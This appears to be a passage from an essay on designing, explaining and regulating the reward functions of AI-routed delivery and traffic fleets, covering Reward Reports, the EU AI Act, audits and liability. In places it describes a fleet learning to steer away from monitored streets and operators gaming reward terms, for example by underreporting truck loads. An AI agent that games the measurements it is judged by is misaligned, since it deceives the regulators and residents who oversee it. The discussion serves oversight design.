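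Terms that rise and fall together cause a different problem. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $190 a tonne adds about 44 cents a litre. Suppose the designer also penalises fuel use by 50 cents a litre on climate grounds. The van then behaves as if carbon cost about $400 a tonne, while anyone who looks up the carbon weight finds $190. Deleting the carbon term and raising the fuel penalty to 94 cents would give a petrol van practically the same policy, so neither weight means much by itself. Asking people to compare trips can't separate the two weights either, because fuel and carbon change together in every comparison. (The operator's fuel bill is a separate cost, and charging for it as well as for climate damage is correct.)

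Knox and colleagues suggest splitting overlapping terms into parts that don't overlap. A collision penalty, for instance, can become separate penalties for injuries, damage to other people's property and repairs to the car. Each weight then has one meaning, so a function with more terms can be clearer.

### Four forms of reward function

Designers can write the terms themselves, train a model on people's preferences, or ask a language model for code. These options differ in how much people can check by reading:

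| Form | What people can read | What only testing can show | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hand-written terms | Every term and price | Long-run behaviour | Ignores every harm without a term |
| Many detailed terms | Each term, but hardly every exchange rate | Long-run behaviour and the combined effect of overlapping terms | Covers more harms if the prices are sound |
| Model learned from preferences | The questions, the answers and who gave them | Most of what the score depends on | Can include harms that are hard to define, but may pick up biases |
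| Code from a language model | The code | Whether the weights match what people wanted, and long-run behaviour | High when success is easy to measure, unreliable for trade-offs |

A learned reward model is usually a neural network, and reading its training data doesn't reveal everything it rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined models that score chatbot answers. How much these models favoured words about freedom and success or words about love and family depended on which language model the developers had started from. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A small network that learns only from traffic measurements wouldn't inherit such biases, but a city's reward model could if it were built on a language model.

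Tools for looking inside these networks give uneven results. *reward-lens* (2026) looked for six concepts, including agreement and hedging, in two reward models. In one, strengthening the internal signal for agreement raised the score linearly. In the other, none of the six concepts lined up closely with the score.

Designers can instead learn a reward function with a readable form, such as a decision tree, which assigns a score through a series of simple checks. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found trees broadly competitive with neural networks, even on difficult tasks with many variables. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, show how a tree can expose a fault that good behaviour hides. Their agent had to balance a pole on a cart without letting the cart leave its track.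 In the training examples, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the learned tree checked the pole's angle but set no clear limit on the cart's position. A designer could have spotted the missing limit by reading the tree, even though policies trained on this reward still did well from ordinary starting positions.

Reward code written by a language model is easy to read and can be very effective. In the Eureka system, GPT-4 writes reward functions and revises them after each round of training. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Eureka's functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a robot hand that turns objects with its fingers. The most successful machine-written reward used 7 variables and 24 lines of code, compared with 66 variables and 111 lines for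 the human-written one. With the machine-written reward, the simulated hand completed about 5.5 rotations per attempt instead of 4.9, but it lost control of the object slightly sooner.

The researchers chose that function from 100 candidates by counting rotations. A city has no similar count to show whether exhaust, delay and road wear are well balanced, so it can't sort good candidates from bad ones this way. It also can't tell whether a weight is wrong by reading the function. In the highway tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a language model's code did well on the goal with one term but badly on the one that balanced speed against safety.

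Several candidate reward functions may offer less choice than they seem to. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that Eureka often writes the same reward function several times under different names, such as "velocity reward" and "forward velocity reward". Designers should compare how the candidates score recorded trips before treating them as alternatives.

### Accounting for one decision term by term

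Reward decomposition makes a trained agent's choices easier to inspect. An ordinary agent learns one value, Q(s, a), for each action a in state s: the total reward it expects from then on. With decomposition, it learns a separate value for each reward term, and these add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Decomposition splits the predicted reward for each action into parts, such as a van's exhaust, but the agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The stored totals that help operators re-evaluate a policy under new weights provide the same breakdown for a whole policy. All the parts have to predict what will happen under the policy in use. If the exhaust part assumed that the van would always take the cleanest route from then on, the parts would add up to a result that no single policy could achieve.

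Suppose a van reaches a junction and can turn into School Street or Mill Street. These are its expected rewards for the rest of the shift, in invented dollars:

| Term | School Street | Mill Street | Advantage of Mill Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | −41.00 | −42.20 | −1.20 |
| Delay to others | −18.60 | −17.30 | +1.30 |
| Exhaust near people | −6.30 | −5.20 | +1.10 |
| Carbon | −3.10 | −3.30 | −0.20 |
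| Road wear | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| **Total** | **−69.90** | **−69.00** | **+0.90** |

The van takes Mill Street. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a comparison like the last column a reward difference explanation. It also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Mill Street's disadvantages total $1.50. Its advantages of $1.30 for delay and $1.10 for exhaust are each smaller than that, so the explanation needs both. A city that dropped either penalty could expect this van to take School Street instead.

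The table doesn't show why Mill Street causes less delay. Perhaps School Street leads to a junction that the van would block ten minutes later. The figures are also the agent's own estimates, which can be as wrong as the war game agent's prediction that it would hit its friends.

Operators can decompose the reward function of an existing system. *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a language model to split reward code into named parts. The operator should check that the parts add up to the original reward on recorded trips, then train a value estimate for each part.

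### Whether explanations help people

Anderson and colleagues tested decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI, who watched the war game agent choose 14 targets. Some saw bars showing the expected reward of each kind, some saw heat maps of what the network responded to, and others saw both or neither. People who saw the bars described the agent's strategy significantly better than those who didn't. All eight participants who noticed that the agent expected, without grounds, to hit friends had seen the bars.

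Predicting the agent's next move was harder. Accuracy varied with the situation and didn't improve with practice. In three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. Showing residents twenty bars for every turn a van makes would probably overwhelm them too.

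*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found clearer benefits in a Pacman game and a highway simulation. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, and reward decomposition improved their answers in both settings. Adding clips of the agent's behaviour brought no overall improvement. But the decomposition bars almost directly show which reward the agent values more, so the result doesn't show that people could predict what the agent would do.

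More recent evidence is less encouraging. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. When shown a description of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps, people chose the right goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from one goal, losing a life quickly, which was the only one with negative rewards. When shown videos of the agent in similar situations, people chose correctly 53% of the time.

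That explanation, however, split rewards by time rather than by term. If it had split them by term, a bar labelled "ghosts" would have revealed one of the goals, so the study is only indirect evidence against the kind of table shown for the van. Its findings on confidence apply more widely. People were often far too sure of their answers, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation.

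*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) similarly found that explanations with no useful content satisfied users as much as useful ones, but users who received them performed no better than those who received no explanation. Asking residents whether they found a presentation clear therefore can't show that they understand an operator's fleet. The operator could instead show them ten of the van's decisions with the reasons, then ask them to predict the next ten.

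In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly when the explanation showed how the agents' tasks depended on one another. An explanation of a van fleet's behavior may need to include these dependencies as well as the rewards, because each van's best route depends on what the others do.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which people correct a real robot arm that handles its task badly around a person or a laptop. Users demonstrate the right movement either after watching the arm fail or after an explanation of what it has neglected. The explanation is always correct, so the experiment measures how much a correct diagnosis helps. A fleet's designers would first have to find the neglected harm themselves.

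### Accuracy and readability together

Kalra and Brown found some tension between making a reward function readable and keeping it accurate. Their decision tree can average the scores of all its branches, which gives the agent a smooth signal but is hard to trace. It can also use only the most likely branch, which is easy to trace but makes the reward change in jumps. For example, if a tree gives the same penalty to any street with more than 12 grams of exhaust, an agent that cuts exhaust from 30 grams to 20 still gets the full penalty.

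In other cases, one change improves both. Many driving rewards subtract a fixed number for any collision. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this number is hard to interpret and is the same for a gentle bump as for a fast crash. They describe an alternative that multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed. If speed is in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 15 m/s is almost nine times the penalty at 5 m/s. The formula is slightly longer, but it follows the energy of the impact, so a reader can see why the penalty grows.

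Using money as the unit helps for a similar reason. If the CARLA reward function's penalty for wrecking the car had been in dollars, almost anyone could have seen that it was far too small. A published table of exchange rates, such as 1.6 kilograms of carbon for a minute of delay, also gives outsiders a chance to spot mistakes.

Grouping terms makes a long reward function manageable. If a designer sorts twenty terms into five groups of four, reviewers can make 10 comparisons between groups and 30 within them, instead of comparing all 190 pairs of terms. Health specialists can decide how to weigh soot against other pollutants, and the public can debate how to weigh clean air against travel time. The operator should still keep a separate figure for each term, because a good total for air pollution could hide a rise in soot.

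Designers can also keep the reward function simple by putting the complexity into the measurements it uses. For example, estimating how much exhaust reaches a playground may take a neural network and a wind model that few residents could follow, but specialists can check the estimate against street sensors. The reward function then needs only one term for exposure, a penalty per unit, and residents can debate the size of that penalty without knowing how the model works.

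## What regulators can do with a documented reward function

A regulator can use a written account of a fleet's reward function in four ways. It can make the operator disclose what the fleet optimises, require a particular term or limit, check the fleet's effects against the operator's promises, and decide who pays when the fleet does harm. Each use requires evidence beyond the formula, because an operator can publish an acceptable formula and still run a fleet that behaves quite differently.

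### Disclosure and its gaps

Suppose a city asks the operator of a delivery fleet for its reward function, and the operator sends a page listing five terms, including one for road wear. The page could be accurate and still mislead the city. The wear term might have so small a weight that it never changes a route. Other software might remove certain streets from the agent's options beforehand, in which case the page would omit the most important decision. The page might also describe last year's version of the reward function.

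To catch this, the regulator needs the weights with their units, the discount factor, the step length, any rules that override the agent, and the version number of the software in the vehicles. It should also run the trained policy on trips it chooses. If two routes take equally long and only one crosses a fragile street, a loaded truck with a working wear penalty should avoid that street. The operator shouldn't see the test trips in advance, because it could train the policy to pass them.

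A disclosure law also has to define which firms it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argues against using the term "artificial intelligence" to do this, because existing definitions include harmless systems, such as game-playing programs, and exclude some dangerous ones. It proposes naming the sources of risk instead: technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, and capabilities such as acting on the physical world.

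For fleets, the safest way to define a law's scope is by application. If a law covered only reinforcement learning, an operator could have engineers retrain a conventional route planner every night and produce much the same traffic. A rule for any software that routes more than, say, 500 vehicles in one city would cover both.

### Reward Reports

The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed give disclosure a standard form. Each has six sections:

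| Section | Main contents | A question it could answer for a city |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Operator, dates, contact | Which version was in the vans in March? |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, quantities in the reward, quantities only monitored, known failures | Does the operator track exhaust without penalising it? |
| Institutional interface | Agencies, affected groups, explanations, ways to contest decisions | Where can residents near the ring road complain? |
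| Implementation | Reward terms and their scaling, measurements, data, algorithm | How did the operator choose the price of delay? |
| Evaluation | Simulations, tests, required standards | Did the simulated drivers respond to the fleet? |
| System maintenance | Review schedule, events that trigger a revision, changelog | What changed after the last complaint? |

If the operator monitors a quantity but leaves it out of the reward, the report has to include the reason. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to record the alternatives they rejected. Without that record, a regulator can't easily tell whether a less harmful version was feasible.

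Each report sets a date for its next review and lists events that trigger an earlier one, such as a measurement that crosses a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. The changelog records every revision and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other machine learning documentation, which tends to describe a model at one moment.

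"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes example reports for four systems. One covers MovieLens, a film recommendation site. It gives the whole reward (90% of the weight on a film's predicted rating and 10% on its recent popularity) and traces changes back to 1997. Another covers BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. The chatbot's designers contributed to the report, but according to its entry on retraining, the team had not made the schedule public. In a third, on DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, one entry reads only "Not documented". Even an entry with no information is useful to a regulator, because it identifies a question to ask.

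### An imagined traffic controller

The fourth report concerns traffic. Project Flow is a real research simulator, but Gilbert and colleagues invented the deployment, in which Caltrans uses reinforcement learning to smooth traffic at a freeway exit in the Oakland and Berkeley area. The controller recommends lanes and acceleration to automated cars. With the report's values filled in, its reward is:

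r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle ahead. Because the report gives the weights, a reader can check the trade-offs. A car that follows half a second too closely lowers the reward by 0.05 points, the same as slowing the traffic from 25 metres per second to 24.95, and a traffic engineer might well object to that trade-off.

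The reward has no term for exhaust, noise or traffic on nearby streets, and the changelog records the consequences. The system starts on January 1, 2021, and Caltrans agrees to meet the two cities every six weeks. In February, the designers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres because real traffic is worse than they predicted. On April 1, Caltrans reports that the controller holds back diesel vehicles. The agencies start counting these vehicles but don't change the reward, since accidents and drivers' complaints haven't risen. In May, the counts show a significant drop in diesel traffic at the exit, but nobody acts. On June 12, the cities call an emergency meeting. Diesel vehicles are now driving through residential areas near Emeryville, a neighbouring city, and residents complain of slightly more air pollution and much more noise.

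In this story, the agencies had ten weeks' warning, but they counted vehicles at the exit, not on the streets where the diesels had gone, and Emeryville was not represented at the meetings. The report also calls for a review after any "significant" shift in the monitored quantities, but leaves the agencies to agree on what that means. A numerical trigger, such as a 20% rise in diesel traffic on any of ten named streets, would have made it harder for them to delay.

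### The EU's documentation duty

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring such reports for some systems. Under Annex IV, providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation that explains their key design choices, how much each parameter matters, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". For a reinforcement learning system, a full explanation would have to include the reward terms and their weights.

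The annex is weaker on side effects. It requires providers to state their assumptions about the people on whom they intend the system to be used, a description that fits passengers better than residents beside the road. Providers must describe trade-offs only in the technical solutions they adopt to meet the Act's requirements, so they could leave out how the reward function weighs delay against exhaust. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that providers must keep the documentation up to date throughout the system's life, and that its readers are national authorities and the organisations that deploy the system, a list that does not include residents.

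According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

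A European version of the Interstate 24 system, which sets speed limits and warns drivers of slow traffic, would probably qualify. A private route planner for delivery vans probably wouldn't, however much congestion it causes, because safety isn't its function. The same goes for software that charges parked cars when the grid is clean. The Act as adopted in 2024 also left motor vehicles mostly to separate vehicle-approval laws. These boundaries could still move, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

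The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (according to the law firm Garrigues). It postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including road traffic, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws (according to the law firm Paul, Weiss). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as more cosmetic than real and thinks they have only given Brussels more time. Until then, a city that wants this information will have to ask for it in a contract or permit.

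### Reporting rules for automated vehicles

Rules written specifically for automated vehicles concentrate on safety. In the United States, a 2021 standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required companies to report certain crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and makes it an offence to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Neither the order nor the Act itself requires companies to report congestion, emissions or road wear.

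California's Public Utilities Commission went further in 2020 by requiring robotaxi companies to report their vehicles' fuel type, total miles and miles driven with passengers. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate carbon emissions and empty driving, but not the delay to other drivers or the damage to roads.

### Prescribing a term or a limit

A regulator can also tell the operator what to optimise. Suppose it orders the operator to penalise other people's delay at 0.3 points a minute, intending this to equal 30 cents. Only the ratios between weights affect the policy, so the operator can weaken the penalty by multiplying every other weight by ten. The required number is still in the code, but it is now equivalent to 3 cents a minute, and the van in the two-route example goes back to the street.

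The regulator therefore also has to specify the unit. It can require every term to be in dollars and check the operator's own cost terms against its accounts. An operator that spends 50 cents a minute on vehicles and labour couldn't then enter them as $5.

A limit avoids this problem, but the regulator has to specify where and over what period it applies, since a fleet can meet a citywide average by concentrating the harm on one street. The rule must also cover abnormal conditions. Gilbert and colleagues describe the South Australian blackout of 2016, when extreme weather and low wind output led the grid to draw more power from the neighbouring state of Victoria. This overloaded the connection between the states, and the whole South Australian grid failed. It was unclear how the national electricity rules applied to key companies in such conditions. A regulator that limits a fleet's traffic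 past a school should specify what happens during a flood or an evacuation.

Some limits can be enforced outside the learned policy. When Google used reinforcement learning to cool its data centres, it checked the system's decisions against safety constraints that human operators had defined. A regulator can inspect checks like these without understanding the neural network. The method works well for weight limits and closed streets, where software can check immediately whether an action breaks the rule.

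To give public bodies power over a dominant fleet, the white paper turns to antitrust law. American antitrust enforcement has long focused on whether mergers raise prices or lower quality for consumers. That test would miss much of the congestion a fleet causes, because many of the people it delays aren't its customers. The white paper suggests four other tools:

- Under the rule of reason, which asks whether a restriction on competition is justified, regulators could compare the operator's design with the alternatives in its Reward Report.
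- Under common carriage, a fleet above a certain size would owe everyone fair and equal access, and a third party would set or oversee its performance targets.
- Infrastructural regulation would separate the private service from access to the road, and let public inspectors check that the fleet's sensors don't exclude some road users.
- Computational antitrust would use software to simulate the effects of a merger.

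The last two could conflict. A simulation might find that merging two fleets reduces congestion, because the combined firm bears more of the delay its vehicles cause one another. But the merger would also leave the city dependent on a single operator for its traffic data and much of its transport.

### Auditing outcomes

To audit a fleet, a regulator needs a forecast the operator made before release, measurements the operator doesn't control, and a comparison with places where the fleet doesn't drive. The Volkswagen case shows why the measurements must be independent. Software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut emissions during it. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

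A fleet can do something similar without anyone intending it. If the reward function takes its exhaust readings from the city's ten air monitors, the agent will learn to avoid those ten streets. Pollution at the monitors falls, and other streets get the traffic. The city can guard against this by keeping some monitors out of the training data and moving them from time to time.

An operator whose fleet causes harm can also dismiss real failures as false alarms. If the city checks 200 streets, about ten will fail a test with a 5% false alarm rate even if the fleet is harmless. Retesting the failing streets with new data would leave only about one in 20 of those false alarms.

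An audit can establish that exhaust is higher than the operator predicted, but not why. The operator may have left exhaust out of the reward function, given it too low a weight, or used an old emission model. With the documented reward function, the regulator can find out which of these happened and order a specific correction as well as a fine.

### When a fleet's sensors become the public standard

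Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. The white paper describes a form that works through measurement. Once a fleet dominates a city's traffic, its sensors become the main way to observe the roads, and public agencies have an incentive to redesign the roads to suit those sensors.

At a four-way stop, for instance, automated cars might respond only to the distance of other vehicles and ignore eye contact, hand gestures and horns. The operator could improve the cars, or the city could change the rules for crossing. The white paper quotes Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who proposed working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". It compares this proposal with the history of jaywalking, in which people came to see pedestrians as a problem for cars, and pedestrians largely gave up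 control of the street.

Suppose a fleet of 5,000 cars gives a city accurate live travel times for free, and the city saves money by no longer paying for its own traffic counters and pedestrian surveys. Official delay figures now cover only vehicles on streets the fleet uses. When the city lengthens the green lights on those streets, people on foot wait longer to cross, but nobody records the extra wait. A competitor with 50 cars can't prove that it meets a delay standard based on the larger fleet's data unless it buys that data.

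The city can prevent this fairly cheaply. It should write its own definition of each measure, keep enough sensors to check the operator's figures, and require the operator to share its data in a format that competitors can also use.

### Responsibility for harm

Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its product causes, whatever its intentions, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to prevent a harm it should have foreseen. Negligence is difficult to prove for a system that learns, because the producer can argue that nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour. Reward Reports would weaken this defence by recording what the designers expected and which alternatives they rejected.

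Documentation could also help a court divide the blame. In the white paper's example, a fleet learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighbourhood. The designers may be at fault if they failed to document the behaviour, the city's planners if they approved the fleet despite a documented risk, and the fleet's managers if they knew of the risk and hid it. To decide among them, a court needs dated reports and the version of the software that was running.

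Negligence liability can also discourage honest reports. A designer who writes "may send diesel trucks past the school" creates evidence against her employer. The company's lawyers may prefer that she write nothing, or that she list 400 conceivable harms so that no single warning stands out. The law could respond by treating a missing entry as evidence of fault. Strict liability does more to encourage honest reports, because the firm pays for the harm regardless of what it wrote down and so gains by finding problems early.

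Neither rule does much about congestion. If a fleet delays 50,000 drivers by ten seconds each a day, they lose about 139 hours in total, but none of them has a reason to sue. A public charge is a better way to deal with small delays spread across many drivers, while liability works better for concentrated losses, such as a shop that closes because the fleet blocks its street.

Administrative law becomes relevant when a firm takes over a public function. A company that shows it can optimise traffic lights might ask to run them. According to the white paper, it might then have to take on some of a public agency's duties, such as answering freedom of information requests. The paper also borrows three tests from legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz for whether an AI vendor is acting for the state. A court would ask whether the vendor performs a function that traditionally belongs only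 to government, whether the government compelled or strongly encouraged its actions, and whether public and private roles have become deeply entwined. A vendor that counts as a state actor must respect the same constitutional rights as a government agency.

A company that ran a city's traffic lights would struggle to deny that it was performing a public function. An ordinary delivery fleet would probably count as a private business under all three tests, even if it clogged the roads, because private businesses have always chosen their own routes.

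### Whether to regulate the reward or the result

The main argument for disclosure is that residents can object to the value judgements in a reward function before the fleet arrives, while they are still easy to change. One such judgement is how many minutes of other people's delay are worth a minute of the operator's time. If residents have to wait until harm is measured, shops may already have closed.

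A city could publish the prices that an operator's reward function puts on public harms, and let an auditor check the operator's own costs in confidence. Operators will object that reward functions are trade secrets. A competitor could profit from the trained network, the demand forecasts or the operator's detailed costs, but it would gain little from knowing that the reward function prices road wear at 20 cents a kilometre.

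Outsiders could also exploit a published reward function. If the fleet avoids streets with many pedestrians, residents could inflate the pedestrian count on their own street. But secrecy offers limited protection. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, without having seen Google's code. Publishing the formula also lets honest readers find such weaknesses, though the operator may reasonably keep the exact sensor thresholds private.

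Prescribed terms can also become outdated, since a regulation may take longer to amend than a reward function. A rule stays current longer if it refers to a published price schedule instead of containing a fixed number.

The most serious objection is that a stated objective may reveal little about behaviour. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which changed its news feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". A regulator would probably have approved of that goal, but the change increased negative and divisive content. The company balanced hundreds of parameters and updated them several times a day, and a former employee said its data scientists could no longer trace the harm back to the change. In a summary of the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that many questions remain about applying Reward Reports to behaviour that is hard to interpret.

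A regulator that limits outcomes, or charges for harm as New York does for congestion, doesn't need to interpret a reward function. How well this works depends on how quickly the harm appears and whether anyone can reverse it. A city can measure delay within weeks or months and order the fleet back to its old routes, so it needs to know little about the reward. Road damage may stay hidden for years, and a street market may never recover. For these effects, the regulator should see the reward term and its test results before release, then check both against later measurements.

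### A specimen entry for road wear

The following entry is for a fleet of delivery trucks. All its figures are invented except the approximate fourth-power rule. Suppose a kilometre of main road costs $200,000 to resurface and lasts for a million passes of a 10-tonne axle. Each pass then costs 20 cents a kilometre. A residential street that costs the same to resurface but lasts for only 200,000 passes has a fragility of 5.

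A loaded truck with 4 tonnes on its front axle and 8 on its rear does 44% as much damage as a 10-tonne axle, so it pays about 9 cents a kilometre on the main road and 44 cents on the residential street.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Term and version | Road wear, version 2.0.0 (new term, so the city must approve it) |
| Purpose | To make the fleet count the repair costs it causes, and to keep loaded trucks off weak streets when a reasonable alternative exists |
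| Formula | Penalty per pass = price × fragility × kilometres × Σ (axle load in tonnes / 10)⁴, charged when the truck uses the road |
| Data | Axle loads from scales at the depot, with random roadside checks by the city; street fragility from the city's pavement records |
| Weight | $0.20 per kilometre for a 10-tonne axle; plausible range $0.15 to $0.30; the operator subtracts any public fee for the same damage |
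| Left out | Delay from roadworks, which the congestion term covers; damage to the trucks, which the operator already pays for |
| Author | The city's pavement engineer sets the price and fragility; the operator's routing team writes the code; the city's transport department approves both |
| Test before release | With two equally quick routes, a loaded truck must choose the main road over the residential street |
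| Known gaming | Reporting loads 10% too low cuts the penalty by 34%. Trucks may move to streets with no pavement record, so those streets get the highest fragility. Splitting a load between two trucks reduces wear but adds traffic, so the city also tracks total kilometres. |
| Review trigger | Resurfacing costs change by 20%; the operator buys a heavier truck; the city introduces a road fee; loaded-truck passes double on any residential street within a month; or inspections of 100 streets over two years differ from the predicted wear by more than 25% |
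| Response | The pavement engineer publishes a decision within 30 days of any trigger |
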